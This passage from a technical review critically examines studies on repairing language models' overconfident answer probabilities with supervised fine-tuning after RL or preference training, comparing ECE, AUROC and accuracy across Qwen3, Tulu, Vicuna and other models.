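| SFT | 0.20 | 19.4% | 8.31 |
| SFT | 0.70 | 57.6% | 18.75 |
| SFT | 0.90 | 83.5% | 19.66 |
| SFT | Always retrieve | 100% | 19.75 |

The clearest benefit of fine-tuning is more control over how often the model looks things up. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the fine-tuned model's share of lookups from 1.6% to 83.5%, but barely changes the original model's share. At a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model gets 95% of its maximum gain with 58% of the lookups.

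The researchers also claim that the fine-tuned model gains more accuracy from lookups at similar retrieval rates, with 0.43 points per percentage point of lookups against 0.36 for the original model. But they measure each gain from that model's own starting accuracy, and the fine-tuned model started 1.7 points lower. The original model reached 62.1% accuracy with lookups on 21.5% of questions, and the fine-tuned model reached 60.8% with lookups on 19.4%. The difference in lookups explains only part of that gap, so better calibration didn't make the system more accurate at this retrieval rate.

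The original model might also offer more control over retrieval than the test suggests. Its confidence rounds to 1.000 in all six of its highest bins on TriviaQA, but accuracy rises from 45% to 94% across them, so the scores must still differ in later decimal places. An operator could sort questions by the unrounded score and retrieve documents for, say, the lowest 58%. Xie and colleagues tested only fixed thresholds up to 0.9, so we can't judge from their results how well this would work.

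### Labels, loss or self-distillation?

Self-distillation probably isn't what repaired the confidence scores, although Xie and colleagues call their method post-RL SFT with self-distillation. Average ECE fell the most on the four classification tasks, which used no self-distilled text. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, self-distillation supplied the answers the model learned to write, but the researchers measured its confidence in a separate "Yes" or "No" judgment. The targets for that judgment came from checking answers against the datasets.

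In this recipe, self-distillation mainly protects accuracy, which fell when the researchers trained on GSM8K's original solutions instead. They don't report that run's calibration, or a run trained on correct answers without the "Yes" and "No" examples. Either result would help separate the effect of training on the model's own text from the effect of the correctness labels.

The labels weren't sufficient by themselves, though, because GRPO received the same information about correctness as rewards and its confidence remained extreme. This comparison is the study's best evidence for the maximum-likelihood argument. Both runs used the same starting model, data and number of steps, but only the run that minimized cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, produced graded confidence. GRPO did train on newly sampled answers while fine-tuning used fixed ones, but that difference seems unlikely to explain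 a fourfold gap in ECE.

The DPO run is much weaker evidence about preference training in general. Preference pairs normally contain two plausible answers. When the rejected answer is an empty string, the model learns only that some answer is better than none. The label pairs for classification and self-evaluation are more informative, but they don't resemble human preferences between two full responses.

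### A missing baseline and a narrow test

The study doesn't compare fine-tuning with temperature scaling, which divides a trained model's logits by one fitted number. This matters because the original model already ranked answers fairly well. A developer could measure that model's accuracy at each level of unrounded confidence on some labeled questions, then replace its confidence scores with those accuracies. This should bring ECE close to zero on similar questions without any fine-tuning.

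A single temperature would probably work less well on TriviaQA. It leaves a confidence of 0.5 unchanged, but the original model's confidence is 0.5 where accuracy is about 30%. Correcting this would also require adding a constant to the logit.

The increase in AUROC is stronger evidence for fine-tuning than the fall in ECE, because rescaling alone can't change AUROC. Fine-tuning raised it on every task, including from 0.829 to 0.908 on TriviaQA from memory, so the model must have learned something new about which answers were likely to be correct.

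Xie and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same seven tasks, so it is unknown whether it can apply this to other tasks. The training questions were different from the test questions but shared their format, subject matter and self-evaluation prompt wording. Zhang and colleagues found that their method for repairing stated confidence transferred well from tool use to chemistry but hardly at all from chemistry to tool use. Xie and colleagues could have run a similar test by training on five tasks and evaluating on the other two.

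The researchers also fine-tuned only one model, although they measured the calibration of five. GLM-4 9B, another open model, would have been an informative second case. Without further training, its average ECE was already 0.041 on the classification tasks but 0.205 in self-evaluation. The same fine-tuning could have improved the calibration of its answer-token confidence only slightly and might have made it worse.

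### Had RL trained this model?

Xie and colleagues call their result a repair after RL because, they write, GRPO is the final training step for Qwen3 models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which they cite for this, gives a different account of the 4B model's training.

According to the report, only the flagship models go through the full four-stage process:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions.
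2. GRPO on 3,995 problems with checkable answers.
3. More supervised fine-tuning, so that one model can answer with or without lengthy reasoning.
4. RL on more than 20 kinds of general tasks, with an algorithm that the report doesn't name.

Alibaba's developers trained the smaller models, including the 4B, by distillation instead. They first trained them on text from larger Qwen3 models, then used on-policy distillation with Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship as the teacher. In a comparison on the 8B model, this second step gave better results than direct RL and took about a tenth of the computing time.

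So the original Qwen3-4B may have learned its extreme confidence from teachers trained with RL, without going through RL itself. Fine-tuning could correct extreme confidence from either source, but testing the remedy as Xie and colleagues describe it requires a model whose confidence RL changed directly.

Their experiment further complicates this because it used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an updated version released after the technical report. Alibaba's Qwen team lists this checkpoint's training stages only as "Pretraining & Post-training". Two other documents make some RL plausible. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an RL method that the developers used for "the latest Qwen3 models", but doesn't specify which sizes. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a later family that also handles images, describes distillation for small models followed by a section on RL. Neither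 document establishes how Alibaba trained this checkpoint.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also describes an early version of the remedy in the third stage of the flagship process, which fine-tunes the RL-trained model partly on its own filtered answers to preserve its performance. After this stage, Qwen3-32B's score with reasoning rose from 50.4 to 61.3 on an internal test of recognizing questions with false premises. The model may have become more aware of what it doesn't know, but the new training data also covered many other tasks, and the developers didn't publish calibration results. They then applied more RL, whereas Xie and colleagues recommend ending with supervised fine-tuning.

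Xie and colleagues started the supervised run from the released Qwen3-4B checkpoint, whose training history is uncertain. They could have avoided that uncertainty by fine-tuning the model from their own GRPO run, which had certainly been through RL. A more complete test would measure calibration before RL, after RL and again after supervised fine-tuning. Olmo 3 would allow this because its developers published every training stage. Without a measurement from before RL, the Qwen3-4B results show that fine-tuning can make an extreme model well calibrated on familiar tasks, but not that it restores calibration that RL had removed.

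## Does supervised fine-tuning repair models trained on human preferences?

Supervised fine-tuning has also repaired calibration in models trained with DPO, at least for multiple-choice answers. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 3,000 exam questions. The models' expected calibration errors (ECEs) fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065, and their accuracy rose slightly. The training targets were the datasets' correct answers rather than text from the models, so the improvement did not come from self-distillation.

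### Training on the answer letter

Xiao and colleagues drew 3,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions from a combined pool of MMLU, MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). They also tested the models on 2,000 questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science dataset that they left out of training. They measured answer-token confidence, normalized over the letters A to D.

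They call their main method calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT). Its loss is

−log π(y|x)

where x is the question with its options and y is the correct letter. Despite the name, the loss has no calibration term. It is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a single token per question, and that token depends on the truth. With one correct answer for each question, the loss is a proper scoring rule for the probabilities the researchers wanted to repair. They made five passes over the data and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

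| Model | ECE before | ECE after CFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy after CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

Sampling noise alone could produce an ECE of about 0.02 on this test, so the Llama model has almost no measurable error left.

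The paper gives two conflicting explanations for the repair. According to the main text, the models learn facts about the subject, such as that polysaccharides rarely provoke antibodies. According to the appendix, they learn "patterns rather than knowledge", which is why accuracy hardly changes. The results fit the appendix better. Accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 percentage points, while ECE fell by 0.10 to 0.17, so most of the improvement in calibration must come from lower confidence. Training with cross-entropy could lower confidence without teaching the models any new facts.

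The repair carried over to ARC-Challenge, where ECE fell by 43% to 83% and accuracy rose by 2 to 9 points. This is a fairly easy test of transfer because the questions have the same four-option format as the training data, and the models had already trained on school science from OpenBookQA. Xiao and colleagues leave free-form answers to future work. They also don't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether CFT made the models better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as fine-tuning did for Qwen3-4B.

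### Effects on chat responses

A model trained to output single letters might get worse at conversation. To check this, the researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o as judges on two sets of chat prompts, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The table shows how often the judge preferred a model's response to an opponent's. In the first column, the opponent is the same model before CFT. In the other columns, it is GPT-4o (AlpacaEval) or GPT-4 (Arena-Hard).

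| Model | CFT against original | AlpacaEval, original | AlpacaEval, CFT | Arena-Hard, original | Arena-Hard, CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 51.7% | 21.4% | 22.6% | 44.6% | 45.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 46.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 62.5% | 24.2% | 22.9% | 19.4% | 19.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.0% | 26.0% | 26.8% | 18.9% | 18.3% |

The scores show no consistent loss, but such comparisons are noisy. For example, the judge clearly preferred Olmo's responses after CFT to its earlier ones, but Olmo's score against GPT-4o fell slightly.

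### CFT against temperature scaling

Unlike the Qwen3-4B experiment, this study includes temperature scaling as a baseline. Whether CFT does better than temperature scaling depends on how we measure calibration error. The ECE figures so far cover only the letter the model chose. Class-wise ECE is the average of four ECEs, one for each letter, which compare the probability the model gives that letter with how often it is correct.

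| Test and measure | Method | Llama | Vicuna | Olmo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain, chosen letter | Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.060 | 0.067 | 0.080 |
| | CFT | 0.024 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.065 |
| ARC-Challenge, chosen letter | Temperature scaling | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.099 |
| | CFT | 0.069 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| In-domain, class-wise | Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.040 |
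| | CFT | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.080 | 0.071 |
| ARC-Challenge, class-wise | Temperature scaling | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.120 | 0.091 |
| | CFT | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.061 |

In-domain, CFT had lower calibration error than temperature scaling on the chosen letter for all four models, but temperature scaling had lower class-wise error for all four. On ARC-Challenge, CFT was much better on the chosen letter for Olmo and Mistral, effectively tied for Llama, and worse for Vicuna. The researchers chose the temperature that minimized ECE on a validation set, but they don't specify whether this was class-wise ECE. If it was, that would help explain temperature scaling's lower class-wise error.

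CFT may also have left the models with different biases for different letters. Suppose a model gives 0.8 confidence to its answers but is right 70% of the time when it picks A and 90% when it picks D. If it picks the two equally often, the errors cancel and the ECE on the chosen letter is zero, but the class-wise ECE is not. The paper's plots for the Llama model show errors that differ between letters and cancel when combined.

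The results also changed when Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 14 bins instead of ten. On the chosen letter, CFT led in five of eight comparisons instead of six. Its largest win over temperature scaling, for Olmo on ARC-Challenge, became a loss, as the error with temperature scaling fell from 0.116 to 0.027 and the error with CFT rose from 0.023 to 0.057. Four extra bins are unlikely to cut an error by three quarters, so the second set of figures probably comes from a different run or a different temperature.

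The results for label smoothing are harder to explain. Its softer targets should lower confidence more than CFT does, as they did for Huang and colleagues. Yet it left the Llama model with an ECE of 0.190, compared with 0.024 for CFT. The label-smoothing and CFT runs here probably differed in something else, such as training settings, so we can't conclude much about label smoothing from this baseline.

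### Training on the question as well

Xiao and colleagues also tried a second method, regularized CFT (RCFT), which aims for higher accuracy. It trains the model to predict the text of the question as well as the answer, and adds a penalty for miscalibration:

−log π(y|x) − Σ log π(x_t|x_1, …, x_{t−1}) + λ D(p, c)

Here x_t is a token of the question, c is the model's confidence in each of the four options, p is a set of target confidences, D is the squared difference between p and c, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. No dataset lists the right confidence for a question, so the researchers estimate the targets with an alternating procedure:

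1. They sort the training questions into bins by the model's highest confidence.
2. They calculate the model's accuracy in each bin.
3. For each question, they set the target for the model's preferred letter to the accuracy of its bin. The other three letters share the rest, in their original order.
4. They train the model on the combined loss, then repeat the process with the updated model.

Suppose a model gives the four options confidences of 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and it is right on 70% of the questions in that bin. The paper's formula gives targets of 0.70, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09. The preferred letter has a target of 0.70 whether or not it is correct. When it is wrong, the penalty works against the rest of the loss, which pushes the model toward the correct letter.

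With λ = 1, RCFT raised the Llama model's in-domain accuracy from 62.3% to 83.4%, with an ECE of 0.090. Olmo reached 85.1% with an ECE of 0.099, Mistral 83.0% with 0.098, and Vicuna 60.2% with 0.047. The researchers also varied the strength of the penalty, and the table shows their results averaged over the four models.

| Penalty | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 88.1% | 0.102 |
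| λ = 0.4 | 80.6% | 0.156 |
| λ = 1 | 77.9% | 0.083 |
| λ = 1.8 | 43.4% | 0.041 |
| Penalty only | 25.5% | 0.005 |

Without a penalty, the Llama model reached about 90% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.088, close to the 0.104 it would have had if it had been certain of every answer. With the penalty alone, all four models had almost no calibration error, but their accuracy fell to roughly 25%, the level of random guessing, because the penalty does not reward correct answers.

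Xiao and colleagues recommend λ = 1 as a balance between accuracy and calibration, but the results for individual models give little support for this. Compared with no penalty, λ = 1 changed ECE by less than 0.002 for Llama, Olmo and Mistral and lowered their accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Only Vicuna's ECE clearly improved, from 0.122 to 0.047, but its accuracy fell by 23 points. A weaker penalty, λ = 0.4, worsened both accuracy and ECE for every model. One likely problem is that the penalty's targets come from accuracy on the training questions. As the model memorizes those questions, its accuracy on them approaches 100%, and the penalty no longer discourages near-certainty.

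The accuracy gains are hard to believe. Without the penalty, Vicuna's accuracy rose from 43% to 83% on questions from 57 academic subjects, medical exams and elementary science. But 3,000 questions can't contain most of the facts needed to answer 2,000 different ones. On ARC-Challenge, RCFT was no more accurate than CFT (79.9% against 80.0% for Llama), so what the models gained from the question text didn't help them answer new science questions.

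Overlap between the training and test questions would explain this pattern. The paper describes the sets as separate, but it gives 3,000 as the total number of training questions, while its appendix mentions 3,500 from MedMCQA alone. However, CFT used the same answers for training and gained at most 4 points in-domain, so overlap isn't certain. The ARC-Challenge results are safer evidence for CFT because the researchers didn't train on that dataset.

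### Does high accuracy rule out calibration?

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between CFT and RCFT by dividing models into two regimes. The threshold between them, a\*, is the highest accuracy that training could produce in a model with an ECE of zero. Models with accuracy below a\* are in the "calibratable" regime and can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while models above it are in the "non-calibratable" regime and can't have an ECE of zero. The researchers place the original DPO and RLHF models below the threshold and the RCFT models above it. Their conference poster describes a fundamental trade-off between ECE and accuracy in the non-calibratable regime.

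Their bounds use a quantity called target calibration error (TCE), the average absolute difference between a model's probabilities for the options and those of the best calibrated model. For a model with accuracy a, they prove three results:

- Class-wise ECE is never larger than TCE.
- TCE is at least C|a\* − a|, where C is an unknown positive constant.
- For every accuracy a, some model has a TCE of at most 2|a\* − a|.

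If a\* were 60%, for example, some model with 50% accuracy would have a TCE, and therefore a class-wise ECE, of at most 0.2.

These results don't establish a trade-off. At each accuracy, the upper bound holds for at least one model, but not necessarily for every model, and the paper acknowledges that poorly trained models can exceed it. The lower bound applies to TCE, and ECE can be much smaller than TCE, so a model far above the threshold could still have an ECE close to zero.

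An accurate model can be calibrated without changing its answers by replacing each confidence level with the model's accuracy at that level. A calibrated model can therefore be as accurate as any uncalibrated one, unless the network can't learn this adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues argue that large networks usually can learn it. If they are right, no model is above the threshold.

Nobody can observe a\* directly, because that would require finding the most accurate calibrated model that training could produce. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold for a given architecture is an open question. They can't assign a model to a regime in advance, so they infer from the training results that the RCFT models have crossed the threshold. Memorization of a small dataset is a simpler explanation for high accuracy and overconfidence, and it doesn't assume a limit on how accurate a calibrated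 model can be.

### Which of these models had preference training?

Xiao and colleagues describe Vicuna as aligned with RLHF, but the *Vicuna Model Card* from its developer, LMSYS, describes version 1.5, the one in this study, as Llama 2 with supervised fine-tuning on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared online. Their own appendix gives the same account. They may have confused Vicuna with StableVicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model that the research group CarperAI trained with RLHF, according to the European Open Source AI Index.

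One of the study's own results also suggests that Vicuna had no preference training. On pairs of preferred and rejected responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, the three DPO-trained models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 71% to 75% of cases, while Vicuna did so in only 23%. Longer responses tend to have lower probabilities, which could explain Vicuna's score being below 50%, but we would expect preference training to have raised the score.

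The study therefore includes no confirmed RLHF model, and preference collapse can't explain Vicuna's original ECE of 0.142. Vicuna's overconfidence must come from pretraining or from supervised fine-tuning on conversations. CFT reduced this error to 0.038, so supervised fine-tuning can repair the calibration of a model whose only earlier fine-tuning was a different supervised kind. The likely reason is that every target in CFT's data depends on the truth, while few tokens in a conversation do.

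Xiao and colleagues call their Llama model a DPO model, but they link to the final version of Tulu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B* page lists this version as the DPO model after a further stage of RL with verifiable rewards, and *TÜLU 3* (2024) also lists the two as separate checkpoints. If the researchers used the linked version, their largest reduction in calibration error, from 0.195 to 0.024, was on a model whose training had ended with RL. That would make it a closer test of fine-tuning after RL than the Qwen3-4B experiment, where the model's training history is uncertain. But the original error would then combine the effects of DPO and RL, which the study can't separate because it has no measurement between the two stages.

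## Does the remedy work when the model reasons before it answers?

Fine-tuning can probably still repair calibration in a model that reasons before it answers, but adjusting the answer token's probability is a poor way to do it. The models that Xiao and colleagues repaired chose a letter straight away, so each letter's probability reflected how strongly the model favored that option. Models trained with RL usually write out their reasoning first. The reasoning has already reached a conclusion by the time the model answers, so the model only has to copy it, and the answer token's probability is close to 1 whether or not the conclusion is right.

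### Where the uncertainty goes

Let r be a chain of reasoning. The overall probability that a model gives answer y to question x is a sum over all the chains it could write:

π(y|x) = Σ π(r|x) π(y|x, r)

Suppose 60% of a model's chains of thought conclude B and 40% conclude C, and the model gives the conclusion as its answer with probability 0.995. Its overall probability of answering B is about 0.60. But in a single response, the answer token's probability is 0.995, whether the chain concluded B or C. The uncertainty is in which chain the model writes, and we can measure it by sampling several responses and checking how often their answers agree.

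Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found this pattern in models that answer questions about images. They used the prediction-rejection ratio to score how well each confidence measure ranks answers (0 is random and 1 is perfect). The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of math problems with pictures.

| Measure | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
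|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Ratio, answer probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Ratio, self-evaluation | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Ratio, agreement among ten answers | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

As accuracy rose, the answer's probability became almost useless for spotting errors, while agreement became more useful. Self-evaluation declined less than answer probability, but it still ranked answers worse in the version trained to reason than in the model that didn't reason, on all four datasets in the study.

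To test whether copying was the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 answers to general-knowledge questions about images and hid every mention of the answer in the reasoning. They kept the answer fixed and recalculated its probability. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model reached without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The test was harder to interpret on MathVista, where hiding random tokens made the ranking much worse, probably because it broke up the calculations.

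### Fine-tuning without reasoning, RL with it

Yaldiz and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on Qwen3 models of three sizes. Each run used only 500 training examples, from either CommonsenseQA or OpenAI's moderation dataset, where the model labels a message "Safe" or "Unsafe". They also tested the models on a related dataset left out of training. For CommonsenseQA this was OpenBookQA, and for moderation it was XSTest, which checks whether a model mistakes harmless prompts for dangerous ones.

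The supervised models answered immediately, and their training loss covered only the answer token. The GRPO models reasoned first, in outputs of up to 256 tokens, and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For both, confidence is the probability of the answer token. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Test | Model | Start | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
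| CommonsenseQA | 1.7B | 67.5%, 0.299 | 68.6%, 0.074 | 73.7%, 0.244 |
| | 4B | 77.0%, 0.210 | 79.1%, 0.088 | 81.8%, 0.170 |
| | 8B | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 |
| OpenBookQA (left out) | 1.7B | 78.8%, 0.190 | 79.2%, 0.046 | 86.2%, 0.115 |
| | 4B | 88.4%, 0.107 | 89.8%, 0.048 | 92.8%, 0.067 |
| | 8B | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 |
| OpenAI moderation | 1.7B | 82.2%, 0.162 | 83.7%, 0.035 | 87.8%, 0.122 |
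| | 4B | 74.1%, 0.243 | 87.5%, 0.053 | 89.0%, 0.110 |
| | 8B | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 |
| XSTest (left out) | 1.7B | 74.9%, 0.230 | 76.0%, 0.119 | 79.8%, 0.202 |
| | 4B | 80.9%, 0.182 | 86.2%, 0.083 | 87.8%, 0.122 |
| | 8B | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave lower calibration error than GRPO in all twelve comparisons, but GRPO gave higher accuracy in eleven. The supervised models stayed well calibrated on OpenBookQA, but their average calibration error on XSTest was about twice as high as on the moderation data.

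GRPO's reductions in ECE come mostly from higher accuracy. If the 4B model had been certain of every CommonsenseQA answer after GRPO, its ECE would have been 0.182, close to the measured 0.170.

The comparison changes both the training method and whether the model reasons. A supervised model that never reasons has no earlier conclusion to copy into its answer, so part of its better calibration may come from skipping the reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues could have separated the two effects by also running GRPO with reasoning turned off. Xie and colleagues ran GRPO on classification questions that Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning, and the model was still far worse calibrated than after supervised fine-tuning. So the training method affects calibration even when the model doesn't reason.

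Yaldiz and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning as an alternative to GRPO, so they didn't test whether it can repair a model already trained with GRPO. They also picked each run's best checkpoint by its score on the test set, which probably makes all the trained models look slightly better than they are.

### Swapping the reasoning

To find out why GRPO left confidence so high, Yaldiz and colleagues had the original models reason through and answer each training question 64 times. The answer-token probability was above 0.99 in 97.6% to 99.9% of the CommonsenseQA answers and 94.6% to 99.8% of the moderation answers. They conclude that GRPO couldn't improve calibration because it had no calibrated answers to reinforce.

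The lack of variety can't be the whole explanation, because a reward of 1 for a correct answer doesn't depend on the answer token's probability. GRPO therefore wouldn't favor calibrated answers even if the model produced plenty of them. The researchers argue similarly in their appendix that GRPO would push a well-calibrated answer token toward certainty. The lack of variety matters more for RL methods that do reward calibration, because they can reinforce only what the model samples.

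They next tested the copying explanation directly. They took a question the model had answered with near certainty, replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different label on another question, and let the model answer again.

| Dataset | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, answers that switched | 92.2% | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| OpenAI moderation, answers that switched | 100.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |

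The model nearly always switched to the label in the borrowed reasoning and gave it a probability close to 1. If the model had checked the conclusion against the question, that probability should have been lower, because the reasoning was about something else. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore describe generating the answer token as an extraction step, in which the model copies the conclusion from the reasoning without evaluating it.

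But the borrowed reasoning had led to a definite label. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the reasoning is hesitant, or whether further training could make the answer token reflect doubt.

### A mixed loss for the answer token

Yaldiz and colleagues then tried to make the model less confident in wrong answers during RL. Their mixed loss applies GRPO to the reasoning and cross-entropy to the answer token. The target for that token is the sampled answer if it is correct, and an even spread of probability over all the options if it is wrong. They chose an even spread because a stronger penalty might make the model give an answer that contradicts its reasoning.

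This target doesn't lead to calibrated confidence, even with perfect training. Suppose a share p of the answers in some group are correct and there are K options. The average target for the chosen answer is

p + (1 − p)/K

If a model is right with probability 0.7, perfect training would give it a confidence of 0.76 with five options and 0.85 with two. On the moderation data, where the models were right about 89% of the time, perfect training would leave them overconfident by about 0.056 on average, which is most of the measured error of 0.076. On CommonsenseQA, it would explain only a third of the error. The cross-entropy term had a weight of 0.001, so training may have stopped well short of the target.

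The table shows averages over the three model sizes.

| Test | Accuracy: SFT | GRPO | Mixed | ECE: SFT | GRPO | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 76.3% | 79.8% | 78.4% | 0.074 | 0.187 | 0.131 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.9% | 91.1% | 92.5% | 0.046 | 0.077 | 0.030 |
| OpenAI moderation | 86.5% | 88.5% | 88.9% | 0.042 | 0.113 | 0.076 |
| XSTest | 83.0% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 0.090 | 0.153 | 0.103 |

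The mixed loss lowered ECE relative to GRPO in every case and usually kept GRPO's accuracy. The main exception is the 4B model on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy fell from 81.8% to 79.2%. Supervised fine-tuning was at least as accurate there and had a lower ECE (0.088, against 0.129 for the mixed loss).

The researchers also tried correcting the confidence scores after training with isotonic regression, which uses labeled examples to fit a rising curve from confidence to accuracy. This cut the plain GRPO models' average ECE from 0.113 to 0.046 on the moderation data, about the level of supervised fine-tuning, and from 0.153 to 0.085 on XSTest. The same correction brought the mixed-loss models' average ECE to 0.033 on the moderation data and 0.049 on XSTest.

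However, if nearly all the scores are near 1, a fitted curve can reach a low ECE just by assigning almost every answer a confidence equal to the average accuracy. Yaldiz and colleagues don't report AUROC, so we can't tell how well any of these scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence across the whole chain

If the uncertainty lies in the reasoning, the probabilities of the reasoning tokens may carry more information than the probability of the answer token. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* on three models built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same collection of math problems. One was trained by supervised fine-tuning on a 32-billion-parameter teacher's correct solutions, one by GRPO, and one by on-policy distillation from the same teacher.

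Li and colleagues score confidence at each token position by averaging −log p over the 20 most likely next tokens. The score is high when one token dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities. With two tokens instead of 20, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. The score isn't a probability and has no upper limit, so it can rank answers but can't be calibrated in the sense of matching accuracy, and so they don't report ECE.

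They used the score in three ways. Before the reasoning started, they checked whether confidence in the first token predicted which problems the model would solve. During the reasoning, they stopped any chain whose confidence dropped below a threshold. Afterward, they ranked 256 finished chains per problem by average confidence and took a vote among the top 10%. The table gives averages over four math benchmarks for the first and last uses.

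| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all chains | Accuracy, vote among top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RL | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The RL model's confidence was the most useful for combining answers. Filtering by confidence raised the RL model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points but lowered the accuracy of the supervised and distilled models by about 5 points each. When Li and colleagues averaged confidence over only the last 40% of each chain and took a vote among the top 5%, the RL model reached 63.5% accuracy.

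More than half of the 5.4-point gain comes from AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition where accuracy rose by the equivalent of three or four problems. Filtering made no difference on AMC 2023. The researchers repeated each test five times with new samples, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty from having so few problems.

On the competition problems, the supervised model's confidence worked best for stopping chains early. When the researchers cut the number of tokens to 30%, the supervised model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.8% to 26.9%, while the RL model's rose from 21.6% to 22.9%. The distilled model's confidence was useful early in a chain but misleading later, when it became higher for wrong chains than for correct ones.

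The RL model's confidence before reasoning had an AUROC of 0.320, which means the model was more confident on problems it went on to fail. This held on all four benchmarks. Li and colleagues describe this confidence as unreliable, but it was still informative, since reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than the distilled model's.

### How can overconfident scores be useful?

The RL model may be overconfident even though it succeeded in the voting test, because voting uses only the order of the scores. Correct chains can rank above wrong ones even if every score is far too high.

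The scores also come from different parts of the output. Yaldiz and colleagues measured the answer token, which copies the conclusion of the reasoning chain. Li and colleagues averaged over the whole chain, including the steps where the model was still choosing between approaches. A chain can contain many uncertain steps and still end with a near-certain answer token.

The voting result is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that GRPO made models worse at ranking correct answers above wrong answers to the same question. They used a different score and counted all pairs of answers, while the vote depends only on the top 5% or 10%. A model could get worse at ordering most of its answers but still put mostly correct ones at the top.

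### What should the fine-tuning pass train?

When a model reasons before it answers, the usual form of self-distillation, which trains the model on its own correct solutions, does not lower its confidence in the answer token. The answer matches the conclusion of the reasoning in every training example, so the loss on the answer token is lowest when the model copies that conclusion with probability 1.

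The developer could instead keep the wrong chains and train the answer token on the correct label. In principle this would calibrate the model's answer probabilities, because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule. But the model would learn to argue for one answer and give another, and it would do so often on questions where its reasoning is usually wrong. The supervised runs by Yaldiz and colleagues trained models to answer without reasoning, which avoids this contradiction but loses the accuracy that reasoning adds.

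Training on the reasoning itself also carries a risk. The supervised model in the three-stage study learned from complete correct solutions, and its confidence didn't help to choose among finished chains. If similar training had the same effect on an RL-trained model, that model's confidence would no longer be useful for ranking its chains. However, Li and colleagues didn't apply the training methods in sequence, and training on the model's own text might disturb the ranking less than training on a teacher's text.

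A separate self-evaluation after the answer is the most promising target, because its "Yes" or "No" isn't already written in the reasoning and its training data can safely include wrong answers. Xie and colleagues used this method on worked GSM8K solutions, and it improved both calibration and ranking. However, the model should give its judgment immediately. If it reasons again first, the "Yes" or "No" may only repeat a conclusion from that reasoning.

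When a model states its confidence after reasoning, the label should be whether that particular answer is correct. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that the model's success rate on the question is the right target only for confidence stated before reasoning, when there is no answer to judge yet. They used RL to train models to state confidence at both points, with a separate target for each. On math problems, their 7-billion-parameter model's ECE was 52.5% lower than that of the best method with a single confidence score.

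*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* averages the two targets, the model's success rate on the question and the correctness of the answer (1 or 0). If a model solves a question 60% of the time, its correct answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. Across all its answers, these targets average 0.6, which matches the success rate. But a model that could recognize its correct answers perfectly would still learn to give them a confidence of only 0.8.

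The same paper offers a way to protect the reasoning. Its fine-tuning stage, CalibSFT, trains the stated confidence on all sampled responses but the reasoning only on correct ones. CalibSFT comes before RL, but the same division of the loss would work afterward. A developer who wanted to change the reasoning as little as possible could leave the reasoning out of the loss.

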